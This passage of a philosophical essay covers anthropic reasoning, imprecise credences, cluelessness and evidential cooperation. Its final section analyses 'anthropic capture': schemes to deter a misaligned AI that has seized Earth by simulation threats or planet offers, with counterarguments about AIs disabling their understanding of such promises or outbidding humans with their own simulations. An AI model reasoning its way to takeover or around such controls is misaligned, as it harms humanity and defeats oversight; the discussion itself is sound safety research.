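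Elga's argument for the 50% uses a man called Al. While Al sleeps, researchers toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads, and they duplicate him whatever the result. The man who wakes up could be Al or the duplicate, after heads or after tails. Elga makes three claims about him:

1. His credence in heads should be 10%.
2. It should still be 10% if he learns that he is Al, because the researchers make the duplicate either way.
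3. It should still be 10% if he learns that he is either Al after heads or the duplicate after tails.

Claim 2 makes "Al after tails" nine times as likely as "Al after heads", and claim 3 makes "the duplicate after tails" nine times as likely as "Al after heads" too. The two tails positions are therefore equally likely, and since tails has a probability of 90%, each gets 45%. "Al after heads" then gets 5%, which leaves 5% for "the duplicate after heads". The man should therefore be 50% confident (45% + 5%) that he is Al.

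Claim 3 is the controversial one. Elga supports it with a case in which only Al wakes up if a coin lands heads, and only his duplicate wakes up if it lands tails. Someone was bound to wake up with Al's memories, so Elga thinks waking up is no evidence about the coin. A critic could answer that this assumes the conclusion, because if the person who wakes up had good reason to think he was probably Al, he would also have good reason to think the coin had landed heads.

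Even if Elga is right, his principle covers only positions that feel exactly alike and belong to the same possible world. He considers a version that also covers different possible worlds and calls it absurd. It would require you to assign equal probability to being where you seem to be and to being a brain in a vat in a very different world.

Elga's principle therefore gives us no probabilities over simulators' values. Suppose a kind simulator runs two indistinguishable copies of you in one possible world, and a cruel simulator does the same in another. If you are 30% confident that the first world is real and 70% confident that the second is, you should assign 15% to being each copy in the first and 35% to being each copy in the second. But the principle doesn't determine how confident you should be in each world. If both simulators exist in the same world, you can count copies, as with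 the historians and the expander, but only if you already know how many each simulator runs.

Elga admits he is somewhat uncomfortable with where this leads. Dr. Evil could protect himself by filling his battlestation with hundreds of brains in vats that share his experiences and will be tortured if they surrender. The Force could respond with thousands of brains that will be tortured if they don't surrender, and Dr. Evil could then add millions of his own. Whether he should surrender would depend on who had made more copies, regardless of either side's aims.

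### Do opposite simulators cancel out?

Some people use indifference to argue that we can ignore simulators' wishes. For each simulator who would reward an act, we can imagine another who would punish it. If the two are equally likely, they cancel, and the act is worth what it would be worth without them.

This descends from a well-known reply to Pascal's wager, the argument that we should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky gives the reply that there are many possible gods, including a "Professor God" who lets only atheists into heaven. He then describes a case that he finds harder, in which a mugger demands five dollars and threatens to use powers from outside the Matrix to simulate and kill an unimaginable number of people if he doesn't get it.

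The difficulty is that the chances have to match almost exactly. If an act brings a reward worth V with probability p, and an equally large punishment with probability q, simulators change its expected value by

(p − q) × V

The two simulators are equally *possible*, but p and q can still differ. If V is a million, p is 0.0011 and q is 0.0010, then the act gains 100 in expected value, even though we are almost certain that no simulator will respond to it. With stakes as large as the mugger's, a far smaller difference would outweigh everything else we care about. Hiller and Hasan, in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, defend a version of the cancellation argument, but their version depends on there being many other possibilities symmetric with the mugger's offer.

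In general, simulators probably aren't equally likely to hold a preference and its opposite. "Reward kindness" and "punish kindness" take about equally long to write down, so a prior based only on simplicity would give them nearly equal probability. But evolution favours some preferences over their opposites. Running a simulation does too, since someone who wanted simulations to crash would be unlikely to keep one running for long. We therefore have some reason to think that trying to crash our simulation would annoy more simulators than it would please.

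This reply works for some acts and not for others. We have no idea whether simulators would prefer us to wear blue shirts or green ones, so it seems reasonable to treat the two preferences as equally likely. Kindness is harder because we have reasons on both sides and no good way to compare them. A simulator from a social species might admire it, but one studying conflict might find kind people useless, and one testing our sincerity might mark us down for being kind in the hope of a reward.

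Philosophers use the word "cluelessness" for being unable to tell whether an act's total consequences are better or worse than those of an alternative. They call it simple in cases like the shirts and complex in cases like kindness. We can tell the two apart by adding a small bonus. If simulators' possible responses to kindness cancelled out, and we had no other reason to choose either way, an extra dollar for being kind should be enough to decide the matter. If the dollar doesn't seem enough, we have no definite expectation about the effect, which is different from expecting it to be zero.

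### A range instead of a number

Imprecise probability can represent that state of mind with a set of probability functions instead of a single number. Each function is a complete and precise set of credences. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, introduces the idea with a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It is natural to feel that no exact figure is right for the chance that the next object is toothpaste, and to answer with a range such as 10% to 80%. Elga rejects that answer, but he quotes several philosophers who accept it, including James Joyce, who considers imprecise credences the proper response to unspecific evidence.

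Suppose our credence that a simulator is friendly runs from 0.02 to 0.80, and we then notice a feature of our world that 40% of friendly simulators' worlds have but only 10% of other simulators' worlds. Bayesian updating changes a starting probability p to 4p/(1 + 3p). Here are five members of the set:

| Probability of a friendly simulator before | Probability after |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.10 | 0.31 |
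| 0.30 | 0.63 |
| 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.80 | 0.94 |

Every probability in the set rises, so the evidence supports a definite change of belief, but the range widens slightly and now runs from 0.08 to 0.94. Suppose an act gains 100 if the simulator is friendly and loses 100 otherwise, so that it is worth doing only if friendliness is more than 50% likely. Both before and after the update, the act is worth doing on some probabilities in the set but not on others. To bring the lowest probability above 50%, the feature would have to be more than 49 times as common under friendly simulators as under others. If the set contained every probability between 0 and 1, no finite amount of evidence would bring them all above 50%.

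"No update" and "no determinate expectation" are therefore different conclusions. The table describes an update without a determinate expectation. The earlier example of someone who stays 75% confident that advanced civilisations favour cooperation describes a determinate expectation without an update. With the minimal reference class, the re-enactor can have neither, because any starting probability stays the same and so a wide range stays just as wide.

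Sometimes even the direction of the change is unclear. Suppose that, according to some members of the set, the feature is four times as common under friendly simulators as under unfriendly ones, while according to others it is twice as common under unfriendly ones. Observing the feature then raises the first group's estimates of friendliness and lowers the second group's. Without an agreed starting point, an argument about other agents' values can support a definite change of belief only if every reasonable reading of the evidence moves the estimate in the same direction.

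### Elga's case for sharp probabilities

Elga argues that a perfectly rational person would never have imprecise credences. Let H be some claim, such as that it will rain tomorrow. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. You know that someone will offer you A and, immediately afterwards, B. Accepting both guarantees a gain of $5, so rejecting both would be irrational.

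If you have a precise credence in H, you never reject both bets, because you accept A if your credence is below 60% and B if it is above 40%. But if your credence is imprecise and ranges from 10% to 80%, each bet is favorable at some values in that range and unfavorable at others. It then seems permissible to reject A and, after that, to reject B.

Elga considers several rules that would prevent this. One is to bet as if your credence were the midpoint of the range, 45%, so that a ticket that pays $100 if H is true would be worth exactly $45 to you. But if your evidence is too unspecific to settle an exact probability, it would be strange for it to settle an exact price. Under another rule, rejecting A would narrow your range to between 60% and 80%, so you would then accept B. But by the same rule, putting on a rain poncho would make you confident of rain, even though you would have learned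 only that you are wearing a poncho.

You could also keep your beliefs as they are and require your later choices to fit your earlier ones. Elga replies with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. B's possible payoffs are the same whether or not she has just rejected A, so he thinks rationality can't require her to accept B in one case and not in the other.

Some philosophers accept the result that Elga finds absurd. Isaac Levi, whom Elga quotes, sees no obligation to use the same probabilities for both choices. Roberts (2013) argues in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence* that Elga's objection fails if imprecise credences are a case of vagueness. On one version of this view, it is vague which precise credence you have, much as it can be vague whether a man is bald. On every candidate credence, you should accept at least one bet, so you should definitely accept one, even if it is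 vague which.

Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, defend the rule of choosing the option with the highest minimum expected value. Over the 10% to 80% range, Bet A's minimum is a loss of $5 and Bet B's is a loss of $7.50, so someone who considered each bet alone would reject both. But anyone who has accepted A can guarantee a gain of $5 by accepting B, so someone who foresees this will accept both.

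This dispute matters less for beliefs about values than it may seem to. Elga allows that the same evidence may permit more than one precise credence. If he is right, the rows of the table describe different reasonable people rather than one person's unsettled opinion. These people all become more confident that the simulator is friendly, but they still disagree about whether to act.

### Cluelessness and unawareness

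DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, uses imprecision to challenge impartial altruism, the aim of doing the most good for everyone everywhere. His argument has three premises:

1. To prefer one act to another on impartial grounds, we must in some sense expect that an idealised version of ourselves, able to add up all the consequences, would give it a higher expected value.
2. If our understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, we have no grounds to expect the idealised value of one act to be higher than, lower than or equal to that of the other.
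3. Our understanding is that coarse, at least because of unawareness: we can describe many possible consequences only vaguely, and others haven't occurred to us at all.

He concludes that we are never justified in preferring one act to another on these grounds, though we can still have other reasons to be honest or compassionate. The consequences he considers include possible interactions with other universes, so the values of distant agents are part of the problem.

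DiGiovanni also rejects a form of the cancellation argument, on which the good and bad consequences we haven't thought of balance out. He says that not knowing which are greater is no reason to think they are exactly equal. Each new consideration we discover should also change our view of those still undiscovered, so any balance would not last.

Grilo (2026), in a post also titled *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, cites Elga's paper as a reason not to worry about this argument. But using precise probabilities doesn't by itself answer DiGiovanni's complaint that any particular number would be arbitrary. Another objection is that we are unaware of many things in everyday life too, yet can still choose sensibly. DiGiovanni answers that we become clueless only when a comparison depends on arbitrary assumptions about how to fill in the details. He thinks everyday decisions usually don't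 depend on such assumptions, while decisions about the good of the whole cosmos do.

In August 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum held a competition for critiques of the argument. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that it drew 76 essays. The judges, including DiGiovanni, awarded the ordinary prizes but withheld a further prize of up to $50,000 because no essay had significantly changed their minds.

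The winning entry, Thornley's *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions* (2026), argues that imprecise credences can justify more preferences than DiGiovanni allows. Suppose your credence in a friendly simulator runs from 10% to 80%, and you can choose $45 for certain, a gamble that pays $100 if the simulator is friendly, or a gamble that pays $100 if it isn't. Neither gamble has an expected gain above $45 at every credence in that range. But if you toss a fair coin to choose between the gambles, your expected gain is $50 at every credence, so you have a reason not to take the $45.

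Such inferior options are harder to identify in real life. Thornley suggested comparing an act with close variants, such as a donation of $5.00 with donations of $4.99 and $5.01. After a commenter's objection, he granted that this test doesn't rule acts out. Jesse Clifton, another judge, pointed out that an act can be the best on one member of the set and terrible on another.

Vinding (2026), in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, criticises the maximality rule, on which we should prefer one act to another only if it has higher expected value under every member of the set. A single exception can then block the preference, even if the act does better under all the other members. He proposes degrees of preference instead. One of his formulas divides the difference between the midpoints of two acts' ranges of expected value by half the sum of the ranges' widths. For the act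 that gains or loses 100, compared with doing nothing, the table's evidence raises this score from −0.23 to +0.02.

But if the lowest starting probability had been 0.01 instead of 0.02, the score after the evidence would be −0.02, and the formula would favour doing nothing. One of the judges in *Results* similarly doubted that the edges of our ranges are clear enough for such a formula to guide us.

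*Unawareness as a computational constraint* (West 2026) treats unawareness as a shortage of thinking time. We may know the relevant facts without having worked out everything that follows from them, and West argues that we can bound how much we are missing. This may suit a chess player, who knows all the rules, but it is less promising for simulators' values, because more thinking time won't supply facts about simulators that we cannot observe.

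Unawareness can also turn a definite update into an indefinite one. Suppose we assign 30% probability to friendly simulators, 30% to hostile ones and 40% to simulators with aims that nobody has imagined. As before, 40% of friendly simulators' worlds have some feature of ours, and 10% of hostile simulators' worlds do. After we observe the feature, the probability of a friendly simulator rises to 80% if none of the worlds made by simulators with unimagined aims have it, but falls to about 22% if all of them do. It rises only if fewer than 62.5% of those worlds have the feature, and we have no way to estimate that percentage for aims nobody has imagined.

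## Acting when other agents' values are uncertain

Someone who can't choose between SSA and SIA may still be able to decide what to do. In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2011) asks which choice best serves an observer's aims, without asking which probabilities the observer should have. His main example is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday, toss a fair coin and wake her on Monday. If the coin landed heads, they put her back to sleep and don't wake her again. If it landed tails, they erase her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, she can't tell which day it is.

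Under SSA, with her awakenings as the reference class, she should then assign probability 1/2 to the coin having landed heads, because she was certain to wake up either way. Under SIA, she should assign 1/3, because two of the three possible awakenings follow tails.

### One coupon, several aims

Each time Beauty wakes, a machine offers her a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. What is the most she should pay? Let the price be x pounds. She will make the same choice at every awakening, so after heads she loses x once, and after tails she gains 1 − x twice. If she cares about the total, her expected gain is

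½ × 2(1 − x) − ½ × x = 1 − 3x/2

which is positive for any price below about 67p. If she cares about the average gain per awakening, the factor of 2 disappears, the expected gain is ½ − x, and she should pay no more than 50p.

| What Beauty cares about | Highest price | Rule whose odds this matches |
|---|---|---|
| A cause that all the winnings go to | 67p | SIA |
| The total welfare of everyone who wakes | 67p | SIA |
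| The average welfare of those who wake | 50p | SSA |
| Only herself, where "herself" means anyone with her mind | 50p | SSA |
| Only herself, where "herself" means this particular body | 67p | SIA |

The selfish cases are clearest in a version where the coin determines whether the researchers create one person or two. A person who identifies with her body doesn't care about a heads world in which the researchers created somebody else, so losses after heads count half as much for her.

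Armstrong finds a counterpart to the reference-class problem here. If Beauty cares about the average welfare of a wider population, the most she will pay rises from 50p with no outsiders to about 65p with ten, and approaches 67p as their number grows. SSA likewise gives results closer to SIA's when the reference class includes many bystanders.

He also thinks the presumptuous philosopher becomes less puzzling. In his version, the larger universe has a trillion trillion times as many observers as the smaller one, and the number of philosophers making the same bet is larger by the same factor. A philosopher who cares only about her own winnings should bet at even odds, but one who cares about everybody's should accept odds of a trillion trillion to one, because that many times more philosophers win if she is right.

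Bets may therefore be a poor way to settle what Beauty should believe. Someone who combines SSA with evidential decision theory usually bets like someone who combines SIA with causal decision theory, which counts only what an act brings about. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) gives more support to using bets. It finds that when payoffs add up and people follow causal decision theory, someone who assigns 1/3 to heads always maximises her expected total, while someone who assigns 1/2 sometimes doesn't. But the lower total doesn't count against assigning 1/2 if Beauty wants a high average instead.

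### What the choice still depends on

The coin example makes it easy to overlook a large assumption, that Beauty knows the chance of each outcome. Armstrong's theory still needs the probabilities that an outsider who lived in none of the possible worlds would assign to them. These are easy to find with a fair coin.

Suppose the number of awakenings depends on the researchers' character instead of a coin. Curious researchers wake Beauty twice, considerate ones wake her once, and the coupon pays £1 if they are curious. If q is her credence, before the experiment, that they are curious, she should pay up to 2q/(1 + q) if she cares about the total and up to q if she cares about the average. Those prices are 18p and 10p at q = 10%, and 95p and 90p at q = 90%. The choice between total and average never changes the price by more than about 17p, but her opinion of the researchers can change it by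 almost the whole pound. If she can only place q within a wide range, the theory gives her a wide range of prices.

Sleeping Beauty at least knows what her other selves want. Armstrong extends the theory to agents who are not identical, who look for a "self-confirming linking", a belief about how their choices are connected that comes true if they all hold it. "We will both cooperate" can be such a belief. But agents with different aims may disagree about how to share the gains, a problem Armstrong sets aside.

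### From a twin to a large universe

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) applies a similar idea to agents who will never meet. Under ECL, an agent promotes distant agents' values because its own choice is evidence that similar agents choose the same way.

The argument begins with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose between keeping a small prize and giving the other player a larger one. Each does better by keeping the prize, whatever the other does, but both do better if both give than if both keep. If the other player is an exact copy of you in an identical room, you will almost certainly either both give or both keep. Evidential decision theory therefore recommends giving, while causal decision theory recommends keeping because your choice doesn't affect your copy's.

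Oesterheld extends this to twenty people, using a game adapted from Douglas Hofstadter. Each player can either cooperate, which adds $2 to everyone else's account, or add $5 to their own. If all twenty take the $5, each gets $5, and if all cooperate, each gets $38. The players aren't copies, but the organiser has told them that they think alike about strange problems like this one. Someone who cooperates for that reason can reasonably expect many of the others to do the same.

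The last step is to consider a universe so large that it contains many agents who reason as we do but want different things. One agent might care only about reducing suffering and live where little suffering remains. She could reduce it by one more unit, or use the same effort to build a thriving society of artists and scientists, worth 100 units to distant agents who value such things. Elsewhere, an art lover whose world is full of both art and suffering could relieve the suffering while giving up little of what she values. If the two reason alike, each can take her own generosity as evidence of the other's, even though they never communicate.

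This argument for cooperating is stronger when the other agents are far away, because we know less about what they will do. Oesterheld imagines a postal worker who can predict players' replies almost perfectly and who tells you that 18 of the other 19 will take the $5. Your own choice then gives you almost no new evidence about theirs, so the usual reason to cooperate is gone. We often have such information about other people on Earth, but we have none about civilisations beyond the reach of our telescopes. However, we also don't know what those civilisations want, which makes cooperating with them harder.

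Many philosophers would reject the argument for cooperating even when the other agent is a copy. In a survey that Oesterheld cites, about 30% of professional philosophers gave causal decision theory's answer to a closely related puzzle, and about 20% gave the opposite answer.

### When helping pays

For two agents, Oesterheld derives an exact condition. Let b be the benefit that a cooperator gives the other agent, and c the benefit that the cooperator forgoes. P(C|C) is the probability that the other agent cooperates if I do, and P(C|D) the probability that it cooperates if I don't. Cooperating is worth P(C|C) × b to me, and refusing is worth P(C|D) × b + c. Cooperating is therefore better when

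b > c / (P(C|C) − P(C|D))

With perfect correlation the denominator is 1, so any b larger than c is enough. If the other agent is 80% likely to do whatever I do, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, and b must be more than 5/3 of c. If they are 0.51 and 0.49, b must be more than 50 times c.

The formula assumes that each side's help benefits the other. If each side guesses the other's values correctly only one time in ten, and a wrong guess does neither good nor harm, the expected benefit falls to b/10 and the threshold rises from 5/3 to about 17. If one attempt in twenty also does as much harm as a correct guess does good, the threshold is about 33. If harm is as likely as help, no benefit is large enough to make cooperation worthwhile. Someone who doesn't know whether help or harm is more likely therefore can't tell whether to cooperate. The same problem arises with the simulators who might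 reward kindness or punish it.

In this calculation, the benefit to me depends on how well the other agent understands my values, not on how well I understand its values. But if I am guessing at its values, an agent whose reasoning and evidence resemble mine is probably guessing at my values too.

### Five preconditions

Oesterheld lists five conditions that agents must meet to benefit from this kind of cooperation:

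1. They care about the state of the world, and not only about their own actions or states of mind.
2. They care about what happens in parts of the universe where other cooperators may live.
3. Others can find out their values in enough detail.
4. Others have the power to promote those values.
5. Everyone ends up better off than if each had pursued only their own aims.

Someone whose only moral rule is never to lie fails the first condition, but someone who also wants fewer lies everywhere meets it. Oesterheld's invented Namuhs fail the fourth because we can do nothing for them. They care only about members of their own species, who could not survive under our laws of physics. A queen who wants only paperclips and a king who wants only staples, each with 100 tons of steel, fail the fifth because either ruler who makes what the other wants has less steel left for their own goal.

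The third condition is the hardest to check, but Oesterheld argues that it requires less than it seems to. People help one another even though they can't fully describe their own values. We also don't have to identify any particular species, because it is enough to benefit many cooperators. He thinks we can roughly estimate some of their values from human psychology and evolution.

An objector might say that we are sure only of our own values and should therefore promote only those. Oesterheld replies that we don't know how common our own values are either. People on Earth already disagree widely, so nobody has good reason to think their own values are typical. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats their own values as the safe guess, but it doesn't tell us which other values to promote.

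### Leaving the question to successors

Oesterheld relies largely on later people and machines to find out what other agents value. Without knowing this ourselves, we can research the subject, spread the idea of cooperation and try to ensure that advanced AI systems reason well about decisions. A better-informed successor could then work out the details. Leaving the details until then also protects against our mistakes, because an AI that discovered there was nobody to cooperate with could stop trying, whereas one we had built to serve alien values directly would carry on.

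In the example above, if successors guessed correctly half the time instead of one time in ten, the threshold would fall from 17 to about 3.3. If there were also only an even chance that they carried out the plan, the threshold would be about 6.7. It is uncertain how much more accurate they would be, since they too might have only one civilisation to study. Oesterheld adds that we would still need to give an AI good values, because it would bring those values to any compromise.

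He also suggests that, in the meantime, we could give more weight to concerns that many kinds of agent probably share, such as welfare and fairness, and less to loyalty to a particular nation. We could try to prevent war and premature death, which very different agents would dislike. And we could stop trying to make our society care more about our favourite cause at the expense of other people's, because if everyone who thinks as we do promotes their own cause, much of the effort cancels out.

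### Weak correlation

Oesterheld responds to the common doubt that distant agents are too different from us for our choices to be evidence about theirs. Even if 99.99% of agents are uncorrelated with us, a billion correlated agents might remain. If our cooperation raises each one's probability of cooperating by one percentage point, we can expect ten million more cooperators.

But that total includes agents who share our values, and when they give up their own aims to help others, they give up ours. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, includes this loss in a general model and shows that, in a large population, what we do ourselves hardly matters. We gain if the help from agents with other values outweighs what agents with our values forgo, with each group weighted by how common we think it is among agents who decide as we do.

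Take a million agents with our values and a million with one other set of values. Suppose our cooperating makes each agent in the first group 1% more likely to cooperate and each in the second 0.1% more likely. We can then expect 10,000 more agents in the first group to each give up c, measured by our values, and 1,000 more in the second to each provide us with b. Cooperation is worthwhile only if b is more than ten times c, or more than a hundred times c if the second group guesses our values correctly one time in ten. Halving both percentages changes neither threshold. The overall strength of the correlation therefore matters less than whether it is much weaker with agents whose values differ from ours. Oesterheld expects that it isn't much weaker, because agents with almost any values can use the same decision theory.

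How quickly the gains shrink depends on how fast each side's returns diminish. Treutlein compares two cases, and his formulas give the following gains over not cooperating.

| Credence that a given agent has the other set of values | Gain if value grows with the square root of resources | Gain if value grows with the logarithm of a billion units of resources |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 93% |
| 25% | 5% | 30% |
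| 10% | 0.6% | 9% |

In the square-root case, the gains almost vanish once each side thinks most of the relevant agents share its values. They shrink more slowly in the logarithmic case, where each doubling of resources adds the same amount of value, so a resource-rich agent loses very little value by sharing. Both columns assume each side knows exactly what the other wants.

### Infinite populations and the choice of a compromise

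Oesterheld and Treutlein both assume a finite number of agents in their calculations, although Treutlein says the most likely universe large enough for ECL is infinite. Oesterheld expects that a solution to the problems of infinite ethics would preserve most of his conclusions. Treutlein agrees that this is plausible but is more worried that there may be a continuum of value systems, which could raise entirely new problems.

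The credences in the table raise another difficulty, because in an infinite universe the share of similar agents who hold other values depends on the measure. If that share is 1/2 under one measure and 1/10 under another, the benefit must exceed the loss under the first measure and be more than nine times the loss under the second.

Even if agents knew one another's values, they would still have to settle on the same compromise without talking. Oesterheld proposes that they all maximise one weighted sum of all the cooperators' values, after putting those values on a common scale. Treutlein shows that agents must maximise some shared weighted sum to avoid missing any gains from cooperation, but that putting values on a common scale can leave some agents worse off than if they had never cooperated. He prefers the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of everyone's gains over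 what they would have had without a deal.

That solution can also be unstable. In one of Treutlein's examples, two agents can secure 5 units each by helping only each other. A third agent benefits greatly from their help but can do little in return. The Nash solution for all three gives each of the first two 4.33 and the third 5.67, so the first two would do better to leave the third out. To predict which groups would form, an agent would have to know what the others can do as well as what they want.

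The reasoning also involves a circularity. To learn what my cooperation indicates about a similar agent, I have to work out what that agent would do in its own, somewhat different situation, while it is trying to work out the same thing about me. Treutlein thinks people can still make reasonable guesses. Max Daniel, who commented on a draft of Treutlein's paper, connects this problem with his own doubts that ECL has practical implications for humans.

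## AI systems that reason about being simulated

An AI system can reason about simulators as people do, and some writers hope it will. Suppose a misaligned AI has just taken control of Earth. If it suspects that Earth is a simulation, and that the simulators reward AIs that leave humanity alone, it might spare us without caring about us.

### Deterring an AI with simulations

In 2007 Rolf Nelson posted a plan of this kind to a mailing list. He imagined a rogue AI whose only goal is to complete a calculation to 400 decimal places, and which is about to turn Earth into computing hardware to do it. Nelson proposed publicly promising in advance that, if humanity ended up with a friendly AI instead, he would ask it to create a copy of the rogue AI with the beliefs and observations the original would have had. If the copy tried to destroy humanity, he would switch it off before it finished its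 calculation. If it repented, he would let it finish. A rogue AI that had read the promise on the internet could not tell whether it was the original or the copy.

Nelson realised that people in 2007 might choose a bad promise, so he also suggested promising to ask the friendly AI which promise would have worked best, and then acting as if he had made that one.

Whether a rogue AI has reason to behave well in a simulation depends on its goal. If the goal is to complete a calculation, a simulated copy has something to lose, because a calculation done inside a simulation is still a real calculation. One critic objected that an AI that wants paperclips may not count simulated ones, in which case it would have no reason to behave well. Another pointed out that a rogue AI could make itself unable to understand such promises before it looked at the outside world. But a simulated copy that did this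 would be switched off. If destroying Earth raises the AI's chance of achieving its goal from 90% to 99%, it should make itself unable to understand the promises only if it is more than 91% confident that it isn't simulated.

Bostrom called the general idea "anthropic capture" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to part of the book, lists it among methods of capability control, which limit what an AI can do without changing what it wants. It also lists boxing, which minimises the AI's contact with the outside world. Anthropic capture needs no such barrier, but it works only if the AI reaches the right conclusions about who might be simulating it.

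### An offer of ten planets

In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi (2024) relies on reward more than punishment. He proposes that, if humanity solves alignment and spreads through the universe, our descendants simulate many societies that are about to build powerful AI. If a misaligned AI takes over one of these societies but leaves the humans alone, and changes its own code so that it will keep doing so for at least a billion years, the simulators give it ten planets in their own universe. Otherwise, the best it can expect is a server to run on. It has to change its code before it becomes clever enough to find out whether it is simulated. Because the planets are outside the simulation, the offer also works on an AI that wants real paperclips rather than simulated ones.

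In the debate that followed, Matolcsi gave a simple example. Suppose evolved species keep control of AI half the time, and each species that does so runs two simulations in which the AI takes over. Out of 100 species, 50 lose control, which produces 50 unsimulated AIs that have taken over. The other 50 species produce 100 simulated ones. An AI that has taken over and knows only this should assign a probability of 100/150, or 2/3, to being simulated.

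The calculation is simple only because it assumes many species. If there is only one species, which may or may not have kept control, SIA still gives 2/3, because one case contains two AIs and the other contains one. SSA with the narrowest reference class gives 1/2.

Suppose that sparing humanity costs the AI one planet if it is unsimulated, and earns it ten if it is simulated. At 2/3, its expected gain from sparing us is

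(2/3 × 10) − (1/3 × 1) ≈ 6.3 planets

and at 1/2 it is still 4.5. The choice of anthropic rule therefore makes little difference to the AI's decision in this case.

### What the simulators reward

The AI also needs a belief about what its simulators want. The simple case supplies one by assuming that everyone who runs these simulations rewards mercy, but a real AI would have to guess. Let r be the chance that its simulators, if it has any, pay ten planets for sparing humans, and h the chance that they pay ten for *not* sparing them. The expected gain becomes

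(2/3 × 10 × (r − h)) − 1/3

which is positive only if r is more than five percentage points higher than h. If r is 30% and h is 5%, the AI gains about 1.3 planets by sparing us. If both are 20%, as the cancellation argument would have it, the AI loses a third of a planet. The probability of being simulated is 2/3 in both cases.

Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI*, which he wrote for AIs to read, argues in three steps: first that the AI is in a simulation, then that there are probably several levels of simulation, and finally that the simulator is testing whether the AI is benevolent to humans. Nelson's plan is part of the argument for the third step.

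Matolcsi thinks the step is reasonable. An AI that wonders who would simulate Earth at such a moment should soon think of the successful descendants of a species like ours. He expects those who kept control of AI to have at least as much reason to run the simulation as misaligned AIs do. He also hopes an AI will read his post. If some humans want to make this offer before they know how things will turn out, people in more successful civilisations probably wanted to as well, and some of them may have made it.

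This is better evidence about simulators' values than most of that in earlier sections, because it comes from people saying what they would reward. But it applies only to simulators who resemble our descendants, and the AI can learn nothing from it about simulators who invent worlds unlike their own. Matolcsi admits that humans are in a worse position than the AI, because we have no clear best guess about what simulators expect of us. His only suggestion is that they value what he already takes to be moral.

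The evidence is also weaker if our descendants won't keep the promise. Wei Dai, commenting on the post, doubts that we can make a commitment today that binds people who have already survived. Matolcsi compares the commitment to a child's solemn promise to spend a hundred-millionth of any future fortune on action figures, which he thinks a rich adult would usually honour. Dai replies that money becomes less useful to us the more we have, whereas future utilitarians may value every extra planet equally and so be much more reluctant to give any up. Turchin points out that a young AI won't know whether our descendants will keep the promise either. If it puts the chance at 1/2, it should still accept. In the formula, with h at zero, the expected gain would then be three planets. But this 1/2 rests only on the principle of indifference.

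### Simulators who want something else

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares considers the whole idea wishful thinking. He argues that simulators might just as well reward an AI for achieving its own goals, or for making corkscrews in addition to paperclips. In his view, people imagine simulators who reward kindness to humans because the people imagining them want humans to survive. He uses the corkscrews to illustrate this and isn't suggesting that an AI should take them seriously.

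Matolcsi accepts that an AI might find so many possible simulators that it gives up trying to please them, but he doubts that many are as likely as a successful humanity. The formula partly supports his plan, because simulators who don't care what happens to humans lower r without raising h. The offer can therefore still work even if a large majority of simulators are indifferent. If 10% of simulators reward mercy and the other 90% reward nothing, the AI still gains a third of a planet by sparing us. Simulators who reward ruthlessness weaken the plan much more.

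Lucius Bushnaq suggests that an AI that takes control from humans could offset the simulations humans would have run by simulating its own early life and letting its younger self do as it likes. If humans had a one in 1,000 chance of keeping control, and would have run a million simulations if they kept it, the AI would need only about 100,000 simulations to make its younger self 99% confident that no humans are watching.

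But the younger self may still prefer to spare us. It has a 1% chance of earning ten planets by doing so, and only about one chance in 100,000 of being unsimulated and losing one. To change its mind, the AI would have to run simulations that reward the younger self for ignoring humans. Matolcsi therefore replies that the real drain on the AI's resources is outbidding humanity, since some people would give up far more than one planet to save Earth, while an AI that values all planets equally would not give up more than one planet to keep one.

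### AIs that care only about base reality

Soares also argues that the number of simulations is irrelevant to an AI that cares only about the world outside them. Such an AI would consider the total number of real planets it gains or loses by following a policy. In the simple case, the 50 unsimulated AIs give up 50 planets in total, and the 100 simulated AIs receive 1,000. If each successful species ran one simulation and gave the simulated AI 20 planets, the totals would be the same, but the AI's credence in being simulated would fall from 2/3 to 1/2.

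Matolcsi agrees about an AI that maximises its expected total. He still wants many simulations, because an AI might reason more like a typical human and consider only how likely it is to be in a simulation. Neither version of the offer would work on an AI that wanted only to turn this particular Earth into paperclips, since planets elsewhere would be no use to it.

An AI that thinks in totals cares how much the successful civilisations can offer. Soares thinks they may be far too rare to offer enough. He uses the many-worlds picture, in which humanity succeeds in some branches of reality and fails in others. If success required 75 lucky coin tosses from where we are now, only about one branch in 4 × 10²² would succeed, and the survivors could not secure even one star for the rest by offering everything they owned. Matolcsi answers that the offer can come from any civilisation roughly like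 ours, including those whose history diverged from ours 200 years ago, and that success can't be so rare among all of these. Soares objects that this larger group also contains many more failed civilisations to provide for.

Whether the offer works then depends on the ratio of failures to successes, and it fails only if success is astronomically rare. If one civilisation in 100 succeeds, it has to offer a little over 99 planets to cover the 99 that fail, which is trivial for a civilisation that controls billions of galaxies.

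Each AI that spares us could give up much more than one planet, however. The fastest way for an AI to start expanding might be to turn the whole Earth into a factory, and leaving us alive could delay it. The philosopher Toby Ord has estimated that each year of delay puts about three galaxies permanently out of reach. In the simple case, the reward would have to be worth more than half of what the AI gives up, so ten planets would not make up for even a year's delay. Matolcsi would offer a larger reward. He calculates that a year's delay loses at most a hundred-millionth of the resources within reach, even if aliens are expanding towards us, and he thinks enough people would give up ten times that to save everyone they know.

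### Can the AI tell?

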